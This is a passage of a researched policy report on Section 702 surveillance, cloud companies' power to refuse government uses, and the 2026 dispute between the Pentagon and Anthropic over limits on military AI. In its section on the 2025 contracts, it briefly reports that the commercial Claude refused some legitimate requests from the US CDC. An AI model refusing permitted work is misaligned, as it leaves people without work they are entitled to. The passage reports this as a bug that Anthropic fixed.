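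The figures can be too low or too high. If agents search for the same email address 20 times, the FBI counts it once. But if an agent runs 50 names together and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. Goitein also warned that the FBI has failed to track some of its searches, so the true number could be much higher.

### Misuse and reform

Between 2020 and early 2022, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules, according to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article. They looked for Black Lives Matter protesters, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, journalists, members of Congress and crime victims. The FISA Court described the violations as "persistent and widespread". According to a court opinion from April 2022, one analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a single congressional campaign.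 The Justice Department later found that only eight of the identifiers had strong enough ties to foreign influence activities to justify a search.

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, acknowledges the FBI's "poor record of compliance" even in a fact sheet that argues for renewing the law (Himes (2026)).

Some of these searches look like deliberate attempts to find out about political activity, but others seem to have been routine. ODNI reports one improper search in 2024 that an agent ran as part of the "baseline checks" for a case. In Vaughan's terms, such a search has become normal. When agents consult a database at the start of every case, they may stop asking whether they have a specific reason to search it. The software made this easier by including the data unless someone excluded it.

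Congress made 56 changes to the law in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). The most important ones changed what an FBI agent must do before searching for an American:

- The agent must write down the specific facts that justify the search and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, except in an emergency.
- Only the FBI's deputy director can approve a search for a politician, a political organisation or a journalist.
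- A lawyer must approve any search that runs many terms together.
- The agent can't search only for evidence of a crime, unless someone's life or safety is at risk or the government needs the material for a court case.

The law also requires penalties that increase with repeated mistakes, and consequences for supervisors. This raised the expected penalty for breaking the rules while the software made them easier to follow.

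Compliance improved even before the law passed. An internal FBI audit published in 2023 found that 82% of the searches it examined had followed the rules before the bureau's 2021 reforms, and 96% afterwards. The fall in the number of searches probably matters more. At a 4% error rate, the 119,383 searches in 2022 would have included almost 4,800 improper ones, and the 7,413 in 2025 about 300. ODNI's latest error figures cover a narrower kind of error. In the year to November 2025, Justice Department reviewers who sampled the FBI's searches found no crime-only search that staff had failed to label.

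Crime-only searches increased from 113 to 1,081 over the same period, but the FBI made all of them to meet its obligations in court cases, which can include finding evidence that helps the defendant.

### How much the agencies need it

WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* reports that, according to the government, Section 702 contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. This is strong evidence that the agencies use the programme heavily, but weaker evidence of how much they would lose without it, because they may have other sources for some of the same facts. The comparison with the bulk phone records still favours Section 702, because nobody could name a threat to the United States that those records had helped to stop, while the president's staff use Section 702 material every day.

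The 60% figure also covers the whole programme, but most critics in Congress want to limit one part of it. A warrant rule would apply only when officials wanted to search the collected messages for an American, so the agencies could keep collecting foreigners' messages. Critics say that searching without a warrant gets around the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The government would need a court's permission to tap the cousin in Chicago directly, but it can read the cousin's messages with someone in Karachi because that person is the target.

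CSIS's *Section 702* rejects this argument on the grounds that the government doesn't need a warrant to look at information it already holds lawfully, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities. CSIS adds that the FISA Court has ruled four times that an FBI search of the data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The comparison with tax returns is not very close, because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government.

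Other courts have been less sympathetic. A federal appeals court held that a search of the stored data has to be reasonable in its own right. In February 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, a district court in the same case ruled that the government must normally get a warrant first. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

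The best practical argument against a warrant rule is about timing. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that agents usually search for Americans early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence to persuade a judge. The FBI estimated that in 2025 about 3,900 of its search terms concerned people it was investigating, and nearly 800 were mainly meant to protect the person named, such as a possible victim of hacking. Agents might have enough evidence for a warrant for some of the people under investigation. They would almost never have it for a victim, who hasn't done anything wrong, though they could ask for the victim's consent.

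The FBI's searches for Americans fell by more than 99% between 2021 and 2025, while the number of foreign targets kept rising. This suggests that the agencies depend much more on collecting the messages than on searching them for Americans. An agency, like the hospital with its electronic records, can rely heavily on a programme and still accept limits on part of it. But the remaining searches may be the most valuable, so the FBI could lose more from further cuts than it did from the earlier ones.

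*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news article by the anoni.net community, points out that the proposed warrant rule would protect only US persons. Officials would still not need a judge's approval to search for a foreigner abroad who used an American email service.

### The 2026 lapse

The 2024 law was due to expire in April 2026. Congress moved the date to 12 June, but members couldn't agree on a longer renewal. Donald Trump had once demanded that Congress "KILL FISA" because the FBI had used another part of FISA to wiretap a former adviser to his campaign. But as president he asked lawmakers to renew Section 702. Trump had both feared being a target of the power and depended on it, and people in those two positions can see it very differently.

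The renewal of Section 702 failed for two reasons. Some Republicans wanted a warrant rule, and seven of them voted to block Senate debate on a bipartisan deal (Bullis 2026, *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done*). Many Democrats turned against renewal after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, to temporarily run the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The day before the deadline, 19 House Republicans voted against an extension (Silverio 2026, *Democrat Pushes GOP Leadership To Renew Warrantless Spying*). The extension failed, and Section 702 lapsed.

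The collection continued because the FISA Court had approved a certification for another year in March, and the 2008 law keeps any such order in force until it expires, even if Section 702 is no longer law. Companies still have to hand over messages, and the court can punish those that refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that companies also keep their protection from lawsuits by customers. Something similar happened in 2008, when the Protect America Act expired months before Congress replaced it. The FISA Court ruled that the government could still enforce orders it had given companies under that act.

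The lapse is therefore weak evidence of whether the government could manage without Section 702. Members of Congress could vote against renewal knowing that the intelligence would keep arriving for another nine months. They could also hold out more easily for reforms such as a warrant rule, because doing so did not risk an immediate loss of intelligence.

Supporters began a new push for renewal after Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA's director wrote to Congress that delay would endanger lives. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Himes wanted to act before the new members arrived because he expected "a very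 different 702" if Congress waited until the first quarter of 2027.

The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders on 12 November not to use the defence bill in this way (Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026)). They objected on grounds of openness as well as privacy. To stop the surveillance provisions, a member would have to vote against the whole military budget. Wyden, who had warned about the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act 15 years earlier, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026)).

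As of 4 December 2026, Section 702 had lapsed and Congress was still considering whether to restore it. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders and almost 350,000 under Section 702. Many of the foreigners it now monitors wouldn't meet the stricter test, and the agencies couldn't prepare hundreds of thousands of applications a year, nor could the court review them.

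On 6 June, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to have the agencies identify what intelligence they might lose and look for other ways to collect it. If necessary, they wrote, the agencies should draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Bush had similarly authorised surveillance in October 2001, when FISA already required court orders for wiretaps inside the United States.

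## How cloud contracts limit what a supplier can refuse

An American internet company that receives an order under Section 702 has to hand over the messages the order covers, whether or not it approves. A company that sells computing to a government has more choice, at least until it signs a contract. After that, its ability to refuse a particular use depends largely on the contract's terms, and a government with enough buying power can get terms that rule out refusal.

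### Who controls what

In cloud computing, a customer runs its programs and keeps its data on the supplier's computers. The supplier can therefore cut off a customer remotely by closing its account. Most military contractors lack this power. A firm that has sold an army a truck, for example, can't take it back.

The supplier normally writes an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do with its services, such as spreading viruses or spying on people illegally. It can usually amend the policy by itself. A very large customer may be able to negotiate different rules or insist on the right to change them. The loosest arrangement is an "any lawful use" term, which lets the customer use the product for anything the law allows. Such a term restrains a government less than it restrains a company, because a government can change the law or, as with Section 215, reinterpret it in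 secret.

A cloud company also knows how much capacity each customer rents but generally doesn't look at the customer's data. It sees even less when customers run its software on their own machines. To enforce a ban on mass surveillance, it therefore has to infer the forbidden use from bills and service records, or hear about it from someone else.

If the supplier suspends a service, the customer has to move its data and rebuild the programs that relied on it, perhaps during a war. The supplier loses revenue, risks a lawsuit and may alarm other governments that buy from it. In Emerson's account of power, the strength of the threat to suspend depends on how hard it would be for the customer to find another supplier.

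### Google's exit from Project Maven

Google left Project Maven without breaking its contract. It said the image-recognition software it supplied was for non-offensive uses only. When news of the project spread inside the company in early 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A few days later it published principles for its AI work.

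The Pentagon had months to find replacements, and Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir took on some of the work. Maven was barely a year old and few people relied on it, so the Pentagon lost little when Google left. The protesters got what their letter had asked for, since they objected to their own company being in "the business of war", but other companies went on to build the system.

Google's employees have had less success since then. In April 2024 the company fired 28 people after sit-ins against its work for the Israeli government. In October, Israel Wolman (2026) reported on the Israeli news site Ynet that a group of employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had resigned over sales of AI for military use. They considered the oversight of those uses inadequate, and some colleagues feared that criticism would damage their careers. The contract behind the 2024 sit-ins was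 harder for Google to leave than the one employees protested in 2018, which was small and had an expiry date they could aim for.

### Project Nimbus

Under that contract, Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its military. The companies won it jointly in 2021. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, describes it as a seven-year deal worth $1.2 billion.

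Google knew before it bid on Israel's Project Nimbus contract that it would have little control. In December 2020, Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that they would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government", according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). An internal risk report from January 2021 predicted that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software. The report, which The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes in detail, also warned that customers could use the services for human rights violations in the West Bank.

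Journalists have pieced together the terms from leaked papers and Israeli government documents:

- Google and Amazon may not restrict how Israel uses their products, even when a use breaches the companies' own terms of service. This comes from an investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, republished by The Wire, that drew on a finalised version of the contract.
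- The government may use the services for anything that doesn't violate the law that applies to it, and Israel has exclusive legal jurisdiction over the contract. In effect this is an "any lawful use" term, with the customer's own courts deciding what is lawful.
- The government can change the contract unilaterally and extend it for up to 23 years.
- If Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the interpretation that favours the government prevails.

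Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to assess the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. Google could not follow this advice under the contract's terms, which entitled the government to any service in the catalogue. The Intercept reports that Google made its full set of AI tools available to the Ministry of Defense.

Google would also have trouble learning from its own staff about any misuse, because the plans called for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances to receive government information they could not share with the rest of the company.

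Google's spokespeople have said repeatedly that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy, and that the contract isn't aimed at sensitive military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees much the same in October 2024. But according to an Israeli government overview of the contract, the only terms that apply are the "Adjusted Terms of Service". The finance ministry told The Intercept that these terms are confidential, so outsiders can't check what they forbid.

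Even if Google's statement is accurate, it may mean very little. One of the company's internal reports rated the risk of Israel breaching the acceptable-use policy as relatively low because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". The policy seems to have been written with viruses and sexual images in mind, not air strikes. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the companies could ever cut off service, he said the tender requirements did not allow it.

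Amazon has said much less. In *Google and Amazon* (2026), the digital rights group EFF complained that Amazon had ignored its letters about Nimbus, and that Google had spent more than a year and a half promising answers without giving any of substance.

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for facial recognition (Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). Amazon replied that it could not see customers' workloads, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*. The leaked documents don't show that the software led to any particular arrest, or how carefully people checked its results.

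Israel's negotiators expected to rely on the Nimbus cloud for decades and removed the suppliers' limits before the government started using it. This order was unusual; the tax office had accepted its limit before it came to rely on the program. According to The Wire, the negotiators added the controls because they anticipated legal challenges over how Israel used the technology in the West Bank and Gaza. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) revealed that the government later increased its commitment by requiring state-owned arms makers to buy cloud services through Nimbus.

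Google seems to have accepted these terms more from ambition than need. It estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, from banks and drug companies as well as the government. That averages about $660 million a year, while Google's annual revenue exceeded $180 billion when it bid.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft sold services to Israel's defence ministry under its standard terms, which prohibit using them for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, had used Microsoft's Azure cloud for such surveillance.

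+972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both organisations then built a separate area of Azure for the unit. Until then, the unit's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, which set an unwritten limit on whom it could record. Azure removed that limit by giving the unit room for the calls of millions, and its staff spoke of storing "a million calls an hour".

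Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Another said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank without a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for one. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks. The army said it complied with international law. It later added that Microsoft "is not and has not been" working with it on storing or processing data, which appears to conflict with what Microsoft then found.

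In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, Microsoft reported that its first review had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken the company's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers (Microsoft (2025)). After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review.

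The second review relied on Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents and messages, again without opening the customer's files. It found evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services that supported parts of the reporting. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the ministry.

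Microsoft presumably held many of those records in May, when it cleared the ministry. By August its investigators had a specific allegation, so they knew which unit, country and kind of data to look for. The allegation was also easier to prove, because storing a whole population's calls breaches the surveillance ban even if nobody gets hurt. The May review had concentrated on whether Azure had helped to harm people in Gaza, which would require linking the use of a server to a death. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from seeing.

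Pressure from employees and investors probably helped too. A Microsoft engineer had interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May. In July, 60 investors demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. They held $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion, so they could embarrass Microsoft but had little voting power. Smith announced the suspension in a message to employees that began by acknowledging that many of them cared about the subject, although this doesn't prove that their protests were decisive.

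The decision also cost Microsoft little. In 2023, it expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even at the top of that range, the yearly average would be less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

### What the suspension achieved

The unit had probably moved the recordings before Microsoft disabled the services, seven weeks after the August article. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, the Guardian reported that the unit had held as much as 8,000 terabytes of call data in the Netherlands and moved it out of the country within days of the article. CBS News reported that, according to intelligence sources, the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon, but neither Amazon nor the army confirmed this to the Guardian.

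If the data did go to Amazon, it moved from a supplier that could refuse mass surveillance to one whose Nimbus contract reportedly bars it from restricting how its services are used. The move would also have been fairly easy, because the military was already an Amazon customer. A 2024 investigation covered by Data Center Dynamics found that Israeli military intelligence was using Amazon's cloud to store surveillance material on Gaza's population.

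Before the article appeared, an intelligence officer had told +972 Magazine that the recordings weren't "leaving Azure anytime soon". They left within days, which suggests that Unit 8200 depended on having a very large cloud but much less on Microsoft. The evidence is mixed on whether it needed an outside cloud at all. Some sources said the army's servers alone could not hold so much material, while another said buying more servers would have been much cheaper.

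The suspension still cut Unit 8200 off from specific storage and AI services, even though the recordings had already left the Netherlands. Microsoft also showed publicly that it would enforce the surveillance ban against a military customer, which other customers now have to take into account.

Microsoft continued most of its work with the ministry. It still supplies software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services, including translation, and helps protect Israel against cyberattacks. Amnesty International, which has called for wider action, drew attention to these remaining sales.

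Microsoft closed its inquiry in June 2026 (The National, 2026). Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms the September findings and lists changes to the company's procedures. Microsoft is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, and it has set up a channel for employees to report suspected misuse anonymously. It is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States, which could matter a good deal if cleared employees believe they can't tell headquarters what a customer is doing. None of these changes lets Microsoft inspect a customer's data, so it will still rely on employees and journalists to notice misuse that doesn't show up in its business records.

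### Should a supplier police a government?

People who want suppliers to act usually cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard that both Google and Microsoft say they follow. Under it, companies should look for harm connected with their products and respond to what they find. They should look harder in conflict zones, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an article from IHRB, a British think tank on business and human rights. Andreas Schüller, a lawyer at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, told The Intercept that a company has to react if the risk of misuse grows during a contract, and that ignoring it increases the company's legal exposure. The law on this is unsettled, because courts have almost never decided whether supplying software can make a company complicit in war crimes.

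On the other side, a government answers to voters and courts, while a cloud company answers mainly to its shareholders. Its executives may not know about an attack that the surveillance prevented, and they would bear few of the consequences if they cut off a service that soldiers needed. To police the use of their services properly, they would also have to read customers' files. A company that read an army's files could also read a hospital's or a newspaper's, so customers would have good reason to take their data elsewhere.

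The privacy objection is strong, but Microsoft's second review shows that a supplier can enforce at least some limits without reading a customer's data. The argument from democratic accountability is weaker here than it would be for a government watching its own citizens, because most of the Palestinians whose calls Unit 8200 recorded can't vote in Israeli elections.

A cloud company is badly placed to police its customers by judging whether a particular air strike was lawful, but much better placed to refuse to host recordings of an entire population's phone calls, and to say so before anyone signs. Smith took roughly this position when he told employees that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" but a company, which decides what to offer its customers. A government that dislikes the rule can buy from someone else or build its own system, so the supplier isn't overruling it.

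That freedom also weakens the rule's effect, because if a rival will take the work, as happened with Maven, a refusal mostly changes which company profits. Suppliers could avoid this by all adopting the same limits, but a government running a competitive tender can award the contract to whichever company drops them.

### The terms that decided it

Microsoft and Google both sold cloud services to the Israeli military, under very different terms.

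| | Microsoft and the defence ministry | Nimbus, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Microsoft's standard terms | Confidential terms adjusted by the Israeli government |
| Mass surveillance of civilians | Prohibited | Unknown |
| Supplier's view of use | Its own business records, but not the customer's content | "Very limited visibility" |
| Suspension for misuse | Microsoft disabled some services | The suppliers may not restrict use, even for a breach of their own terms |
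| Supplier's exit | Not public | Difficult for Google; the government can extend the contract for up to 23 years |

Microsoft could act because its own rules applied to the ministry and one of them prohibited a recognisable activity. A vaguer promise to avoid harm had been in force all along, but the May review found no breach of it. Microsoft also had the right to suspend individual services, which made enforcement easier because it could stop the storage without ending the rest of the relationship. Google didn't need such terms to leave Maven, because its contract was due to expire soon and a supplier can leave at expiry without proving misuse.

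The reported ban on restricting the government's use of their services did the most to remove Google's and Amazon's power under Nimbus. Because of it, they couldn't have stopped misuse even if better monitoring had revealed it. The government's right to change the terms and extend the contract matters more over time, because it keeps the companies from waiting for a better moment to renegotiate or leave.

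These terms limit what a supplier may refuse, but a supplier that is free to refuse may still choose not to. Microsoft's ban on surveillance was in force throughout the years when its engineers were helping Unit 8200 move into Azure. Google was most free to refuse in December 2020, when du Boulay had set out the risks and the company could still have decided not to bid.

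## How the Pentagon and AI developers fought over use limits

Google could have declined the Nimbus contract before the Israeli government relied on its cloud. But by the time the Pentagon told Anthropic to give up its limits on military use, the company's model Claude was already running on classified networks, and the limits had been in force for about two years.

### What the companies signed in 2025

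On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The public learned little about the terms until reporters obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the documents, though the government blacked out many passages.

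The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join its staff in simulated crises, and forecast the dangers of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and share data for testing. It hoped to refine the models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems".

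Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. Her criticism is only partly fair, because "autonomous systems" could mean a supply drone as easily as a weapon that picks its own targets. The redactions make it hard to tell which the parties meant.

Later amendments added new work, which the government also blacked out. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the final contract leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation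 within hours.

Whichever account is right, the Pentagon wanted a model that refused less. A developer can put a limit in the contract or train the model to refuse certain requests, and a trained refusal works even when the company isn't monitoring use. Training a model to refuse less can therefore loosen a limit without changing the list of forbidden uses. The Pentagon also had an innocent reason to want fewer refusals, because models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to fix the problem.

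### Anthropic's two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public record of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon selects and kills people without a human decision.

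Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, so it depended almost entirely on the Pentagon keeping its word. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter the model or switch it off after delivery. Microsoft at least had business records that helped it investigate Unit 8200.

The Pentagon knew about the limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began later and then moved quickly:

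- **Autumn 2025.** During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two.
- **9 January 2026.** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national security requires.
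- **26 February.** Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The next morning Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."
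- **9 March.** Anthropic sued in two courts.

The government had never applied this designation to an American company, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier opinion. Hegseth's two threats also contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential. They make more sense as pressure on Anthropic than as assessments of Claude.

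### What the rivals accepted

By late February, Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. OpenAI reportedly finalised its agreement for classified networks on the day Trump and Hegseth acted against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", and the company and the Pentagon later renegotiated some of the restrictions.

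OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it was punishing Anthropic for demanding. The agreement's exact wording would help explain why. An "any lawful use" term already excludes illegal surveillance, so a surveillance ban adds something only if it covers legal surveillance, and then the two terms conflict unless the contract says which prevails. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work.

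The same amendment lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". These engineers may see far more of how the military uses the model than Anthropic could. But if secrecy rules stop them from telling their employer what they see, as with the cleared employees planned for Nimbus, OpenAI may learn little from them. The documents released for Google and xAI have no oversight section, although The Intercept was still waiting for the two companies' agreements covering classified networks.

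Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had already raised the problem of how a company would know whether the Pentagon was keeping to the agreed terms. The war with Iran showed how serious this is. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing campaign, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know.

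In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI systems on its classified networks. DW lists the seven as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection.

### Why "lawful" is a moving limit

A government can widen an "any lawful use" term by changing the law or, as with Section 215, by reinterpreting it. The term can also come to permit more without either change, when a new tool makes a legal activity practical for the first time. Anthropic made this argument to the Pentagon, saying AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" in ways that lawmakers hadn't anticipated.

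Purchased personal data is a good example. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell records about people, many of them from phone apps. Suppose an agency buys three sets of records on a city of one million adults: the movements of their phones, without names; a register of who lives at each address; and a list of donations to political and religious groups. Assume that each purchase is legal. The agency can then combine them:

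1. A phone that spends every night at one address probably belongs to someone who lives there, and the register supplies the name.
2. The phone's other stops show where that person works, worships and sees a doctor.
3. The donation list adds the causes the person supports.

No single set of records contains this profile. If an analyst needed two hours to compile each one, profiling the whole city would take two million hours, or a year's work for about 1,000 people. The agency would therefore profile only a few suspects. If an AI system could do the job for ten cents a person, profiling the whole city would cost $100,000.

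The cost of the work had protected most residents, and that protection disappears without any change in the law, which Mahoney and Thelen would call drift. Unit 8200's small servers had similarly limited whose calls it could keep until it moved to Azure. Under an "any lawful use" term, the agency could ask the model for all one million profiles, as long as combining the records was also legal. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would forbid that request.

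The "lawful" standard can also become stricter. If Congress required a warrant to search purchased data, the new rule would immediately bind the government whichever supplier it used, without anyone renegotiating a contract. Anthropic's wording isn't completely clear either. Profiling a million people is surely mass surveillance, but reasonable people could disagree about profiling the 5,000 who attended a protest. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide such cases.

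### Government or vendor

Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, "not unelected tech executives". He accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Such a veto would also be a practical problem, because a commander can't safely build a plan around a tool if its supplier might object halfway through.

The Pentagon offered two pieces of evidence for this worry. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that a supplier creates uncertainty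 for the military if it provides an essential tool while keeping control over its lawful uses.

Amodei replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. He had told officials that the company had no problem with the one Michael mentioned. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

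That offer greatly weakens the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto, since the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. It matters less to a commander who already relies on Claude, because changing suppliers takes months. Anthropic may have meant its offer of exceptions to help, but a flat ban would have been easier to plan around than one that someone might lift over the phone.

Hegseth's appeal to democracy is stronger here than it is for Unit 8200, because Americans can vote out a government that spies on them, though only if they know about the spying. Voters had no say over the bulk collection of their phone records from 2006 to 2013 because officials kept it secret. An open vote in Congress on autonomous weapons and purchased data would carry more democratic authority than a contract clause or Hegseth's memo.

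### What the two courts decided

Anthropic brought two cases because Hegseth had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). It won the first and lost the second.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
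| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a 2010 law on the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon won, 2–1 |
| Main finding | The designation was unlawful, and the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech | The Pentagon had good grounds to see Claude as a national security risk |
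| What the court did not decide | Whether Anthropic's limits were wise | Whether the designation Lin struck down was lawful |

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In August she ruled that the measures violated the First Amendment because officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She ruled that they also violated the Fifth Amendment because Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand. She found that Section 3252 didn't apply, because it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she didn't consider it sabotage for a supplier to insist openly on contract terms.

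By then, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Its lawyers had also dropped Michael's claim that the company might shut Claude down during an operation, and now argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out in the order that many other software suppliers could do the same.

Anthropic didn't win everything. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. She also didn't require the Pentagon to buy or use Claude, so it remained "free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

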